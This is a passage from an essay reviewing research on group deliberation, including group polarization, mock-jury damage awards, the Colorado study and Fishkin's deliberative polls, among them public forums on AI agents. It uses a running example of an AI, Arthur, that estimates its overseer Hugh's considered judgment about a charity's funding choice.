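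The experimenters could tell whether influence helped only because they knew the correct answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower or which cards to turn over. Lorenz and colleagues chose factual questions for this reason. They complain that much of the earlier research on consensus used topics such as abortion and nuclear power, which have no agreed answer, so researchers could not tell whether a group had become wiser. They also mention an artificial music market in which publishing download counts could turn almost any song of average quality into a hit. Once listeners had influenced one another, a song's popularity was no longer an independent measure of its quality.

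Estimates can be scored for accuracy even on some politically charged questions. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Becker and colleagues found in 2019 that social influence made people more accurate and less polarized even where political bias affected their estimates. The charity could likewise record every programme that its trustees gave a 40 per cent chance of success and check whether about four in ten succeeded, but it can't check their judgments about what it owes the town in this way.

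The evidence against deliberating with others applies to value questions more easily than the evidence for it. In Bern, the confederates gave no reasons, yet participants' answers about trade unions depended heavily on how the confederates had voted. That is a problem however much power unions should have, since a stranger's unexplained "yes" is hardly a reason to change one's politics. The charity could test Hugh in the same way, by sometimes telling him that the trustees favour a move and sometimes that they oppose it. But Moshman and Geil could show that discussion improved their students' reasoning only because the card problem has a correct answer, which includes the 7. If a trustee changes her mind about loyalty to the town after hearing a colleague's argument, an observer can check that she understood it and still agrees with it a month later, but neither check shows that the argument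 was good.

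## Group polarization and mock juries on questions of value

Researchers can record how a group's views change on a question with no agreed answer, even though they can't count its mistakes. Discussion often leaves members, on average, with a more extreme form of the view they already leaned towards, which psychologists call group polarization. If five trustees privately rate the move abroad at 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75 and then polarize, they would finish between 70 and 80 rather than settling near their average of 65. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used such results to argue that discussion is more dangerous than its admirers think. How far his argument applies to Hugh depends on why the ratings rise, and on whether the trustees still stand by them when they get home.

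### From risky shifts to polarized attitudes

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked management students to advise people facing risky choices, such as an engineer deciding whether to leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. The students first answered alone, giving the lowest chance of the company's success at which they would tell him to join, and then had to agree on an answer as a group. The groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had on average. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* explains that research on conformity had led people to expect groups to pull their members towards a cautious average instead. Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem (1962) had participants answer privately again at the end and found that their own answers had become riskier too.

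Psychologists named this the risky shift, but groups became more cautious about some of the stories, such as one about a couple considering marriage despite sharp disagreements. Members had usually leaned towards caution on those stories before they talked, just as they had leaned towards risk on the others.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) found the same pattern in attitudes unrelated to risk. They had French secondary-school students discuss President de Gaulle, whom the students mildly approved of, and Americans, whom they mildly disliked. The groups' agreed answers were more favourable to de Gaulle and more hostile to Americans than the students' first answers, and the students largely kept these views when they answered alone again. According to EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni expected polarization on subjects that people care about personally, whereas few of Asch's participants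 could have cared much about the length of a line. The charity's trustees do care about the clinic, so their situation is closer to the French students'.

Wallach and colleagues and Moscovici and Zavalloni measured both the joint verdict and the members' private opinions afterward. Many other researchers measured only the joint verdict. A choice shift is a difference between the joint verdict and the average of the members' earlier answers. According to Simply Psychology, a group can show a choice shift without its members having polarized. For example, five trustees could agree on 80 while each still privately favors 65.

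### Why discussion moves people further

One explanation is that members hear new arguments, and most of these support the side they already favour. Suppose each of three trustees knows two good reasons to keep the clinic that the others don't, and all three know the same one reason to fund the programme abroad. Each starts with two reasons for the clinic and one for the programme. Once they share them all, each has six for the clinic and one for the programme, and will probably favour the clinic more strongly. This is a hidden profile in reverse, because the facts that only one person knows support the group's first preference. If all three had known the same two reasons for the clinic, they would have learned nothing from one another, and on this account their views wouldn't have shifted.

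The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group. A trustee may like to think she is more generous to distant strangers than most people are. If she rates the move at 65 and then finds that her colleagues rate it at 70, she no longer looks especially generous, so she raises her rating to 75. Hearing their numbers is enough to produce this change, and her reasons may be no better than before.

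These accounts make opposite predictions about a group with two opposed camps. The camps should move apart if people want to stand out in the direction their own camp admires, but closer together if people respond to arguments, since each camp can raise points the other hasn't considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates that set up such camps, and the camps moved much closer together. The groups as a whole also polarized in the usual way, but relatively little. The camps converged less on popular topics, which also fits the account based on arguments, because people are likely to have heard most of the arguments on those topics already.

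The psychologists Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that both processes matter, because comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make shifting easier. In reply, *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defended the view that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. The two processes are hard to separate in practice, because a trustee who learns only that four colleagues favour the move may think of reasons why they would and persuade herself.

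Daniel Isenberg (1986) reviewed 21 articles containing 33 independent tests of these explanations. The effects, expressed as correlations, averaged about 0.75 for arguments and 0.44 for comparison. He concluded that the two work together, with arguments usually having the larger effect. This is moderately good news for discussion, since people ought to respond to arguments, but it doesn't show that they heard a fair selection of them. If the three trustees all live near the clinic, there may be five more good reasons to fund the programme that none of them has heard.

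People can also polarize without hearing anything new. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Repeatedly stating a view made people's attitudes more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated and adopted one another's arguments. A trustee who tells the meeting three times that patients rely on the clinic may therefore leave more certain of it, even though nobody has given her a new reason.

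Solitary reflection doesn't fully protect against polarization. In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that people who spent a few minutes thinking about someone they liked or disliked often came to feel more strongly. Hugh could spend his afternoon alone repeating the same argument to himself. If researchers measure people's views only before and after a discussion, they can't tell how much of the change would have happened if those people had just thought about the question for the same length of time.

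### Mock juries and punitive damages

Punitive damages are money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. Jurors who set them must decide how badly a company behaved and how much it should suffer for it, and they have no record of the correct sum to consult. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied these decisions with more than 3,000 jury-eligible people in more than 500 mock juries of six. Jurors considered a case in which a company had injured somebody and privately recorded a judgment. They then discussed the case and tried to reach a unanimous verdict. Some judgments were sums of money, and others were ratings from 0 to 8 of how severely to punish the company.

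The juries systematically awarded more than the median of their members' earlier awards, which Sunstein and colleagues call a severity shift. In 27 per cent of the dollar verdicts, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest sum any member had written down beforehand.

Averaging could explain part of this. Sums of money have no upper limit, so one or two jurors may name enormous ones. If six jurors write down $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $400,000, $1 million and $5 million, the median is $300,000 and the mean is $1,125,000. A jury that awarded the mean would give nearly four times the median, even if nobody made an argument. But the award would still be lower than the highest juror's figure, so averaging can't explain most of the verdicts that reached or passed that figure.

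Sunstein and colleagues suggest a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror can easily argue that a rich company won't notice a small penalty, but a juror who wants to reduce the award has to sound as if she is defending the company, in front of people who have just read about the victim.

Discussion made the awards less predictable. Juries that heard the same case differed from one another more than they would have if each had just announced the median of its members' private awards. If the arguments for higher awards were simply better, one might instead expect these juries to come closer together, as they would if each were discovering what the case deserved.

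The ratings help explain why. The same three researchers had earlier found that people from different backgrounds largely agree about how badly a company behaved but translate this into very different sums. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, his review of a book covering some twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries, describes the same contrast between shared moral intuitions and erratic awards. Six jurors who all think a company deserves 6 out of 8 have no agreed way to turn that rating into dollars. They may settle on the first figure someone mentions with confidence, and another jury will hear a different figure. Discussion also moved the groups' answers further apart in Buenos Aires. Averaging many juries would remove the scatter but keep the severity shift.

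On the 0-to-8 scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as one would expect from group polarization, while the dollar awards mostly moved in one direction. In Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, Reid Hastie and Sunstein later used the dollar awards as an example of group polarization, but the comparison is between joint verdicts and jurors' earlier private ones. It doesn't show that the jurors themselves came to want to punish the company more. Hastie and Sunstein also note that one can often predict a judge's vote from who appointed the other two judges on the panel. That vote may not reflect the judge's own view either, since she may go along with two colleagues on a case she doesn't think worth a dissent.

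The jury study gives Hugh a reason to ask a panel for ratings instead of sums of money. Which options the panel discusses also matters. In the earlier example, Hugh rated a sound move 65, the clinic 63 and a fraud 0, and a 5 per cent chance of fraud was enough to keep the money at home. If the trustees discuss both options, and discussion pushes each rating a fifth further from 50, a sound move gets 68 and the clinic 65.6, while a fraud stays at 0, the lowest possible rating. The expected rating of the move is then 64.6, still lower than the clinic's, so Arthur keeps the money at home. But if the trustees discuss only the move, the clinic stays at 63, below the move's 64.6, and the money goes abroad. Polarization that affects all the options equally may do little harm to an AI that compares them, but discussing only one proposal can change the decision.

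### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) provides better evidence about what people believe after a discussion. In the study, 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. Everyone in a group came from the same city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants recorded their opinions before and after the discussion.

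Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, report that the liberals became more liberal on all three topics and the conservatives more conservative. The people from Colorado Springs went from close to neutral, on average, to firmly opposed on an international treaty to limit global warming. Views also became more alike within the liberal and conservative groups, even when people gave their opinions anonymously.

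The anonymity matters because in Munich the private ratings returned to where they started. A Colorado participant who had agreed with her neighbours only to be polite could have gone back to her old opinion on the anonymous form. Embarrassment may still have contributed, since people like to be consistent with what they just said aloud, but it can't have been the whole cause. Hugh could therefore avoid the Munich shift by consulting people and then ruling alone, but he could still undergo the Colorado one.

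The Colorado results are less informative about the cause of the shift. They compare the same people before and after they talked, so they don't separate the effect of talking with others from the effect of thinking harder about three familiar controversies. Participants had also chosen where to live, and Boulder and Colorado Springs differ in more than politics. The shift probably wasn't an accident, because both cities moved in the predicted direction on every topic. But the study can't show whether the liberals in Boulder learned something or only encouraged one another.

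### Moral dilemmas judged alone and in company

The Munich groups agreed on more utilitarian ratings than their members gave in private. Keshmirian and colleagues attribute this to normative conformity because, at least in the face-to-face experiment, members' private ratings did not change after discussion.

The result looks like group polarization, but the online figures don't fit the definition. The average first rating, 3.87, was slightly on the disapproving side of 4, the midpoint of the scale, so polarization should have made the groups disapprove more. Instead the joint average rose to 4.11 and crossed the midpoint. (These are averages over many dilemmas, so some single dilemmas may have followed the usual pattern.)

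Conformity doesn't fully explain the shift either. If members gave way to one another equally, the agreed rating would fall near the average of their private ones. Those who disapproved must have given way more often, perhaps because of a rhetorical asymmetry like the one in the jury study. "It saves more people" is a short argument that anybody can check, while someone who feels that a lie or a betrayal is wrong anyway may find it hard to say why. This asymmetry would also make groups look more sensitive to consequences, as *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* found, even if nobody had changed their mind. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

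Another possibility is that members of a group expect less blame. In separate experiments, Keshmirian found that people want to punish someone less for a harmful act done jointly with others than for the same act done alone. A trustee who votes to close the clinic as one of five might reasonably expect the town to be less angry with her than if she had decided alone. Expecting less anger makes the vote easier for her, even though closing the clinic is no better for the patients.

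A Japanese experiment found that private judgments changed in the opposite direction. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 female students whether they should pull the lever in the trolley dilemma. The students answered within five seconds, then again with no time limit, and finally after talking for about five minutes in groups of three or four. The groups didn't have to agree, and every student gave her own final answer.

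| When the students answered | Share who would pull the lever | Average answer, from 1 (absolutely not) to 6 (absolutely) |
|---|---|---|
| Within five seconds | 52.9 per cent | 3.43 |
| After thinking alone | 43.7 per cent | 3.15 |
| After group discussion | 37.0 per cent | 2.96 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the students leaned very slightly against pulling the lever at first, and they leaned further against it with each later answer. By the usual definition, they polarized during the discussion. But the average had already moved by 0.28 while they were thinking alone, and it moved by only 0.19 when they talked. Every student thought alone before the discussion, so a third round of solitary thought might have had the same effect as talking. The students also had some help when thinking alone, because after their first answer they filled in a questionnaire with statements such as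 that it is better to save five lives than one, or that pulling the lever violates a human right. They may have met most of the relevant arguments there.

Hashimoto and colleagues don't think the students had become more attached to moral rules. Agreement with statements about rights and dignity rose, but it didn't consistently predict who would refuse to pull the lever. Unwillingness to be responsible for a death did predict refusal, and the average score for it rose from 4.99 to 5.31. The researchers suggest that people in Japan have more reason to fear a bad reputation among those close to them, and so prefer to do nothing.

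Sharing a verdict doesn't always make people bolder. The Munich groups issued one verdict and could share the responsibility for it, while each Japanese student still had to answer for herself, which might explain why their results differed. But the young Chinese adults studied by Jiang and colleagues also had to agree on one answer, and they became less willing to act, as the Japanese students had. Adolescents in the same study were more willing than the adults to act, both alone and in groups.

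Hugh's fear of responsibility may be either a bias or a reason. If he refuses to close the clinic because he would feel guilty, he may be protecting himself at the expense of 1,000 possible patients. But a person who actively takes away somebody's treatment may also bear a special responsibility for it, and talking to other people may have reminded him of this. Keshmirian says explicitly that her work studies what people find acceptable and does not settle what is right.

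### Learning or distortion

Sunstein's central claim in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) is that discussion tends to move groups and their members towards a more extreme point in the direction they already favoured. Sunstein (2009) gives a stronger warning that when like-minded people cut themselves off and learn to distrust outsiders, nothing interrupts the process, and ordinary people can end up in violent movements. He doesn't think that extreme views are always wrong, and has counted the movements against slavery and for civil rights among those that benefited from like-minded people talking to one another. He objects to how predictable the shift is. If one can predict that a group will become more extreme knowing only how its members lean, then what they say to one another seems to matter very little.

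But a predictable shift can also be the right response to evidence. In the earlier example, each trustee's telephone call about the programme is right 60 per cent of the time. If three trustees each get a favourable answer, each privately puts the chance that the programme is sound at 60 per cent. When they meet and compare their calls, they should all raise their estimate to 77 per cent, because three favourable calls have a probability of 0.216 if the programme is sound and 0.064 if it isn't. Every trustee ends up with a more extreme view than any of them held before, and none has made a mistake. If they learn that all three telephoned the same person and heard the same thing, they should stay at 60 per cent.

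To judge whether a group has gone wrong, one has to know whether its members had different information to share, not just how large the shift was. Arthur could find out by asking each trustee to write down, before the meeting, what she knows and why she holds her view. If the answers are nearly identical and the ratings still rise from 65 to 80, the rise probably comes from comparison or repetition.

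A stricter test would have some people discuss the clinic in groups as usual and others read the same arguments alone, each argument once, with no names and no sign of how many people agreed with it. If the readers' views shifted as far as the talkers' did, the arguments would be enough to explain the shift. If they shifted much less, the talkers had responded to something else, although part of the gap might come from questions and explanations that a written list leaves out.

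The Colorado study gives Sunstein a better argument than predictability does. Groups in the two cities discussed the same questions and moved further apart. If a question has a single right answer somewhere on the scale, at least one city must have moved away from it. If the answer is to the left of both, Colorado Springs moved away; if it is to the right of both, Boulder did; and if it is between them, both did. This applies to any factual belief that divided the cities, such as how much good a climate treaty would do.

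On questions of value, the argument also has to assume that liberals and conservatives are looking for the same answer. Someone who accepts idealizing subjectivism could deny this and say that the residents of each city were learning more about what they already valued. Even then, we can ask, as Luskin, Sood and colleagues do in *Deliberative Distortions?*, whether discussion brings people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. That is close to what Arthur wants from Hugh. By this standard, a group's members could become better informed about their own values even if the group polarized or their opinions became more alike.

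We can check whether an opinion survives more consideration, even though nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude directly. If the people in Boulder and Colorado Springs heard each other's best arguments, and their opinions then moved back towards where they began, the first shift would have depended on which arguments they happened to hear first. The experiments in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* suggest that much of the shift did depend on this, since opposed camps that talked to each other moved much closer together. On this evidence, Hugh has much more reason to distrust a rating that rose after he talked only to people who agreed with him than one that rose after he had heard the other side.

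Sunstein (2000) notes that the groups organised by James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, don't systematically polarize. He attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive material with competing claims about the facts and values at stake.

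## Deliberative polls: what random samples conclude after briefing and discussion

Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the whole public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The AI, Arthur, similarly has to estimate what its overseer, Hugh, would think if he considered a question properly.

### How a deliberative poll works

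*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a deliberative poll is run. The organisers choose a topic and a list of proposals, then prepare a briefing document with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks the document for balance and accuracy. A polling organisation draws a random sample and surveys the people in it before they see the document.

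The sample then meets, usually over a long weekend, and the organisers assign people at random to small groups. Each group's moderator, trained not to hint at their own views, takes the members through the arguments in the briefing and asks for others. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts or politicians with opposing views, who answer them in front of all the groups. At the end everyone fills in the original questionnaire again, confidentially. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire at about the same times without seeing the briefing or joining the discussions.

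The groups never vote on the proposals, even by a show of hands, and they only have to agree on what to ask the experts. A citizens' jury or citizens' assembly tries to reach a shared recommendation and so produces a joint verdict, whereas a deliberative poll produces pooled verdicts given after discussion. If the charity ran a deliberative poll with 200 of its donors, each donor would be in the position of a consulted overseer, and Arthur could take the median of their final ratings.

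### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. A control group of 844 did not attend. The participants spent the weekend in groups of about 13, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

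Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans the other, and most of the people in each party who took a side were on the same side as their party's extreme members. After the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican had moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The control group hardly changed. The table below gives the average ratings for five of the proposals.

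| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the country illegally as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn child a government bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
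| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and Democratic support for the bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. But the parties rarely converged on a middle position. Democrats became more opposed to admitting fewer refugees as Republicans moved towards their view, and support for the bond fell in both parties.

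Participants who had started at 0 or 10 also moved towards one another on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement is expected, because people at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, and a few will do so just by answering carelessly the second time. The control group mostly addresses this problem, because its members who started at the ends had the same room to move, and Fishkin and colleagues found that the participants converged significantly more on every proposal.

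They explain the convergence by what the participants had heard before. Someone who has heard only one side's arguments about refugees can learn a good deal from the other side's. On this account, discussion needn't bring people together on every subject. It brought the parties significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply.

Whether the participants depolarized depends on how depolarization is defined. Fishkin and colleagues measured the distance between two parties. The research on juries and on the two Colorado cities asked whether a group moves further in the direction it already leans, and the participants in America in One Room did so on four of five topics. A follow-up paper, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0, the most liberal,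 to 10, the most conservative. The participants began slightly to the liberal side of the midpoint on immigration and foreign policy, at 4.34 and 3.87, and finished at 3.17 and 2.87. Their scores on health care and the environment also moved a little further left. They moved back towards the middle only on the economy, from 4.26 to 4.79.

So the sample as a whole polarized on four topics out of five while the parties within it converged. This can happen because, if Republicans move a long way towards a position that most people already slightly favour, the gap between the parties shrinks and the overall average moves further from the midpoint. Someone who knew only which way the sample leaned could have used Sunstein's law to predict the direction of most of these changes. But they would have been wrong about the economy, and wouldn't have known that most of the movement on immigration came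 from people who had started on the other side.

### Ten months later

Most of the change didn't last. By July 2020 the average score on immigration had risen from 3.17 back to 4.01, and the long-term effect on policy opinions seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group. Participants had also warmed towards the other party by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale, but much of that faded too.

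The organisers reply that a deliberative poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources, and in this case they also faced a bitter election campaign. The reply suits Arthur. If Hugh approves the move abroad after an afternoon with the reports, and has forgotten most of what was in them by the following summer, his opinion that summer isn't a better guide to his considered judgment than his earlier approval.

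The opinion changes may also have faded because participants moved partly in response to the people they were with, and moved back when they no longer saw them. The effects of conversation don't always wear off, though. The pairs who discussed sharing in the experiment by Ueshima and colleagues kept their new opinions for at least five months. Researchers could test the two explanations by sending participants the briefing and a written record of the arguments ten months later, to read at home. If their Dallas opinions came back, they had probably just forgotten the reasons. If not, the people around them had mattered more than the arguments, at least in written form.

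### Tests for three distortions

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, who proposed full-consideration attitudes as the standard for judging a discussion, looked for signs of social pressure in 21 deliberative polls. The polls took place in Britain, the United States, Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union, and included 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. Each group's discussion of one issue counted as a case, which gave 2,601 cases.

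The researchers tested for polarization, homogenization and domination. In homogenization, members' opinions become more alike, measured by the fall in their standard deviation. In domination, the average moves towards the opinions that the group's more advantaged members (men, the better educated or the better off) held at the start. If people change their minds mainly to win approval or because the confident members talk most, all three should happen in well over half of the cases. If people mainly weigh the arguments, there is no strong reason to expect any of the three more often than its opposite.

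| Change | Share of cases | Average size, on a scale of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5 per cent | Standard deviation falls by 1.3 |
| Polarization | 45.4 per cent | Average moves 2.2 towards the midpoint |
| Domination | 44.7 to 48.5 per cent, depending on the kind of advantage | From 0.8 towards the advantaged to 1.5 away from them |

These effects are tiny compared with the shift of 5 to 15 points in the earlier example of five trustees. They are tiny even though the typical participant moved by about 20 points and the average opinion on an issue moved by about 9.

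The results are good evidence that these groups didn't routinely bully or flatter their members into agreement, but weaker evidence that the members got closer to their full-consideration attitudes. Suppose a slanted briefing pushes every group 10 points to the left. Groups that started on the left will appear to polarize and groups that started on the right will appear to moderate, and if there are equal numbers of each, the average polarization is zero. So the test can detect pressures that arise inside a group, but it could easily miss an outside influence that affects all groups alike.

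Averages can also hide considerable changes in individual opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and suggests that this rearranges opinions in ways standard measures of polarization may miss. For example, a group's average might stay at 65 even though two trustees have swapped positions because each heard a good argument from the other.

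### Why the polls and the mock juries disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The mock-jury study compared joint verdicts with earlier private ones, whereas deliberative polls compare private answers from before and after discussion. Opinions on a scale of 0 to 10 also have less room to move than awards of money.

Luskin and colleagues also point to three features of the polls that most other organised discussions lack. Participants don't have to reach a decision together. Moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer, though not from saying what they think a policy would do. Random sampling followed by random assignment gives each group a mix of people. The jurors, however, had to try for a unanimous award. In a deliberative poll, the briefing would include the case for a lower award and the moderator would raise it, so no juror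 would have to appear to defend the company.

Confidential questionnaires can't be the whole explanation, because the Colorado groups polarized even in their anonymous answers. Those groups were like-minded, while Fishkin's were mixed, which suggests that Hugh should worry more about whom he talks to than about whether they will see his rating. But the studies differ in several features at once, and Luskin and colleagues say that experiments varying one feature at a time are still needed to learn which features matter. Hugh doesn't have to wait for the answer, since the charity could easily adopt them all.

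### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion could help a group in a way that none of these measures would capture. Suppose the trustees consider a third option, splitting the money between the clinic and the programme abroad, and rank the three options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | clinic | split | abroad |
| Treasurer | split | abroad | clinic |
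| Secretary | abroad | clinic | split |

Two of the three trustees prefer the clinic to the split, two prefer the split to sending everything abroad, and two prefer sending everything abroad to the clinic. Condorcet also discovered this problem, in which every option loses to another. If the trustees vote on two options at a time, whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the result.

The options can be placed on a line, with the clinic at one end, the split in the middle and the programme abroad at the other end. Hugh's and the treasurer's rankings fit this line because each likes an option less the further it is from his or her favourite. The secretary's ranking doesn't fit, because she would rather do one project properly than both partially, and so ranks the split last. If she comes to see the choice as one of how much money to send abroad, and moves the split up to second place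 while keeping the same favourite, the split beats each of the other options by two votes to one.

Rankings that all fit one line are called single-peaked, and with an odd number of voters they guarantee that majority votes won't form a cycle. A large group's rankings rarely all fit one line, so List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured the largest share of people whose rankings all fit the same line. For the three trustees, this share is two-thirds at first and 100 per cent after the secretary changes her mind.

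In nine deliberative polls, covering 13 issues, the share rose by 10 percentage points on average. Six of the polls, run for Texas electricity companies, asked people to rank ways of meeting the demand for power. Participants might learn that coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They could then see the options as points on a line from low cost to a clean environment, even if they preferred different points. Agreement about first choices fell slightly, by the measure List and colleagues used.

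The benefit was largest, at about 14 points, on subjects that few people had thought about before. It disappeared on three subjects that people already knew well, including whether Australia should become a republic. It was also larger for participants who knew more at the end (15 points, against 5 for the rest), which suggests that people weren't just copying a ready-made ranking from politicians they liked. The clinic is presumably familiar to people in its town, so polling them might not bring their rankings closer to one line. Even if it doesn't, Arthur avoids circular votes if he pools ratings from 0 to 100, because one option will have the highest median unless there is a tie.

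List and colleagues mention that people could come to arrange the options along the same line by thinking separately. A page in Hugh's folder that listed the options from least to most money going abroad might do for the secretary what the discussion did.

### Deliberative polls about AI

Technology companies have begun to use deliberative polls to ask the public how AI systems should behave. Meta ran its Community Forum on Generative AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. The forum had 1,545 participants, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. *Let the Public Govern AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes two forums on chatbots and agents that together covered six countries. It reports that people were open to many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

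In November 2025, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined the Stanford lab in a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, met online in small groups. Outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing, and some supplied experts for the question sessions.

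*People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the risky uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to local culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred agents to ask users about their culture rather than infer it from location or language.

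When the stakes were high, the participants wanted the agent to ask before acting. They weren't judging an approval-directed agent, but their answers pose a problem for one like Arthur, which can act without asking Hugh. Arthur could satisfy them by predicting the ratings as before and then showing Hugh the big decisions, though this would take some of Hugh's time.

Neither summary gives figures from before and after the discussion, so it is hard to tell how far the discussion produced these opinions. Participants may already have favoured safeguards. Meta lists the guiding questions as how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that people will use agents, so a participant who would rather companies held them back has to dispute the premise of the questions.

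In an October 2025 deliberative poll, participants discussed proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make or inform decisions about people, not systems that generate text or images. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that the poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, along with control groups. The lab is planning a second forum with technology companies for 2026, with more companies and a wider agenda.

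### Volunteers, briefings and the missing comparison

Deliberative polls invite people at random, but those invited can decline. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that the least interested and least knowledgeable people are especially likely to be missing from discussions of this kind, even though deliberative polls pay participants and cover their travel. In America in One Room, the share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the control group. The participants were also a little more liberal from the start.

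A year after the weekend, 59.5 per cent of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues believe that the weekend had made people more politically engaged, so that they followed the campaign more closely and voted more in line with their own policy views. But among those who answered the follow-up, the participants included about 5 points fewer Republicans and 3 points more Democrats than the control group. If everyone had voted for their own party, that alone would have produced about 8 of the 24 points of difference between the two gaps.

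To partly address this, the organisers used the control group to build a model that predicts a person's vote from characteristics recorded before the weekend, including party and opinion of each candidate. The model predicted most participants' votes well but underestimated support for Biden among those with moderately liberal policy views. So the weekend probably did affect some votes, though fewer than the raw gap suggests. On the policy questions, comparing participants' answers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of where they started, but people willing to spend a weekend arguing with strangers may still be easier to persuade. Fishkin and colleagues checked for this and found that participants and controls had been about equally likely to say that their opponents had good reasons.

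Critics also worry about the organisers' control over the agenda. Somebody had to decide which proposals people would discuss, both in the poll on democratic reform that followed *America in One Room* and in the forums on AI.

Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* reports that a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the list for the poll on democratic reform, and notes that political scientists are not the final authority on the subject. A balanced committee can still leave out an option that neither side likes. If the charity's briefing covers only funding the clinic or funding the programme abroad, 200 donors may deliberate well and never consider splitting the money.

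The organisers reply that opposing experts vet the material, that participants can send questions to neutral fact-checkers, and that moderators ask for arguments the briefing has missed. More than 90 per cent of the participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The participants also moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so the organisers weren't pushing them in one direction throughout, but each briefing could still have been unfair on its own topic. A better check would be for two committees with different sympathies to write separate briefings, with each given to half of the groups. If both halves ended with the same views, the choice of author would matter much less.

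The last objection is that a deliberative poll changes many things at once. The participants in Dallas read a briefing, watched videos, questioned experts, talked in groups and ate meals with people they would not otherwise have met. The control group did none of this. The difference between the two groups is therefore the effect of the whole weekend, and it doesn't show how much the discussion contributed.

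Fishkin and colleagues answer that when earlier polls separated information from discussion, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. They add that information alone can make partisans hold their views more firmly, and that they want to know what people think under good conditions, which include both reading and talking. Knowing the combined effect is enough for a government that intends to repeat the whole weekend, but Hugh could take the folder home and skip the meeting, so he needs to know what the meeting would add.

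## Studies that compare private reflection with discussion

Some studies have measured people's opinions after they had taken in information or thought privately, but before they talked with others. The results are directly relevant to whether Hugh would gain anything from a meeting after spending an afternoon with the folder.

### A citizens' jury in Queensland

In 2000, twelve residents of Far North Queensland, Australia, spent four days on a citizens' jury considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road in the region. They visited the road, questioned technical and local witnesses, discussed the options with a facilitator and wrote a report. According to Participedia, the organisers designed the jury to study how citizens' preferences change during deliberation.

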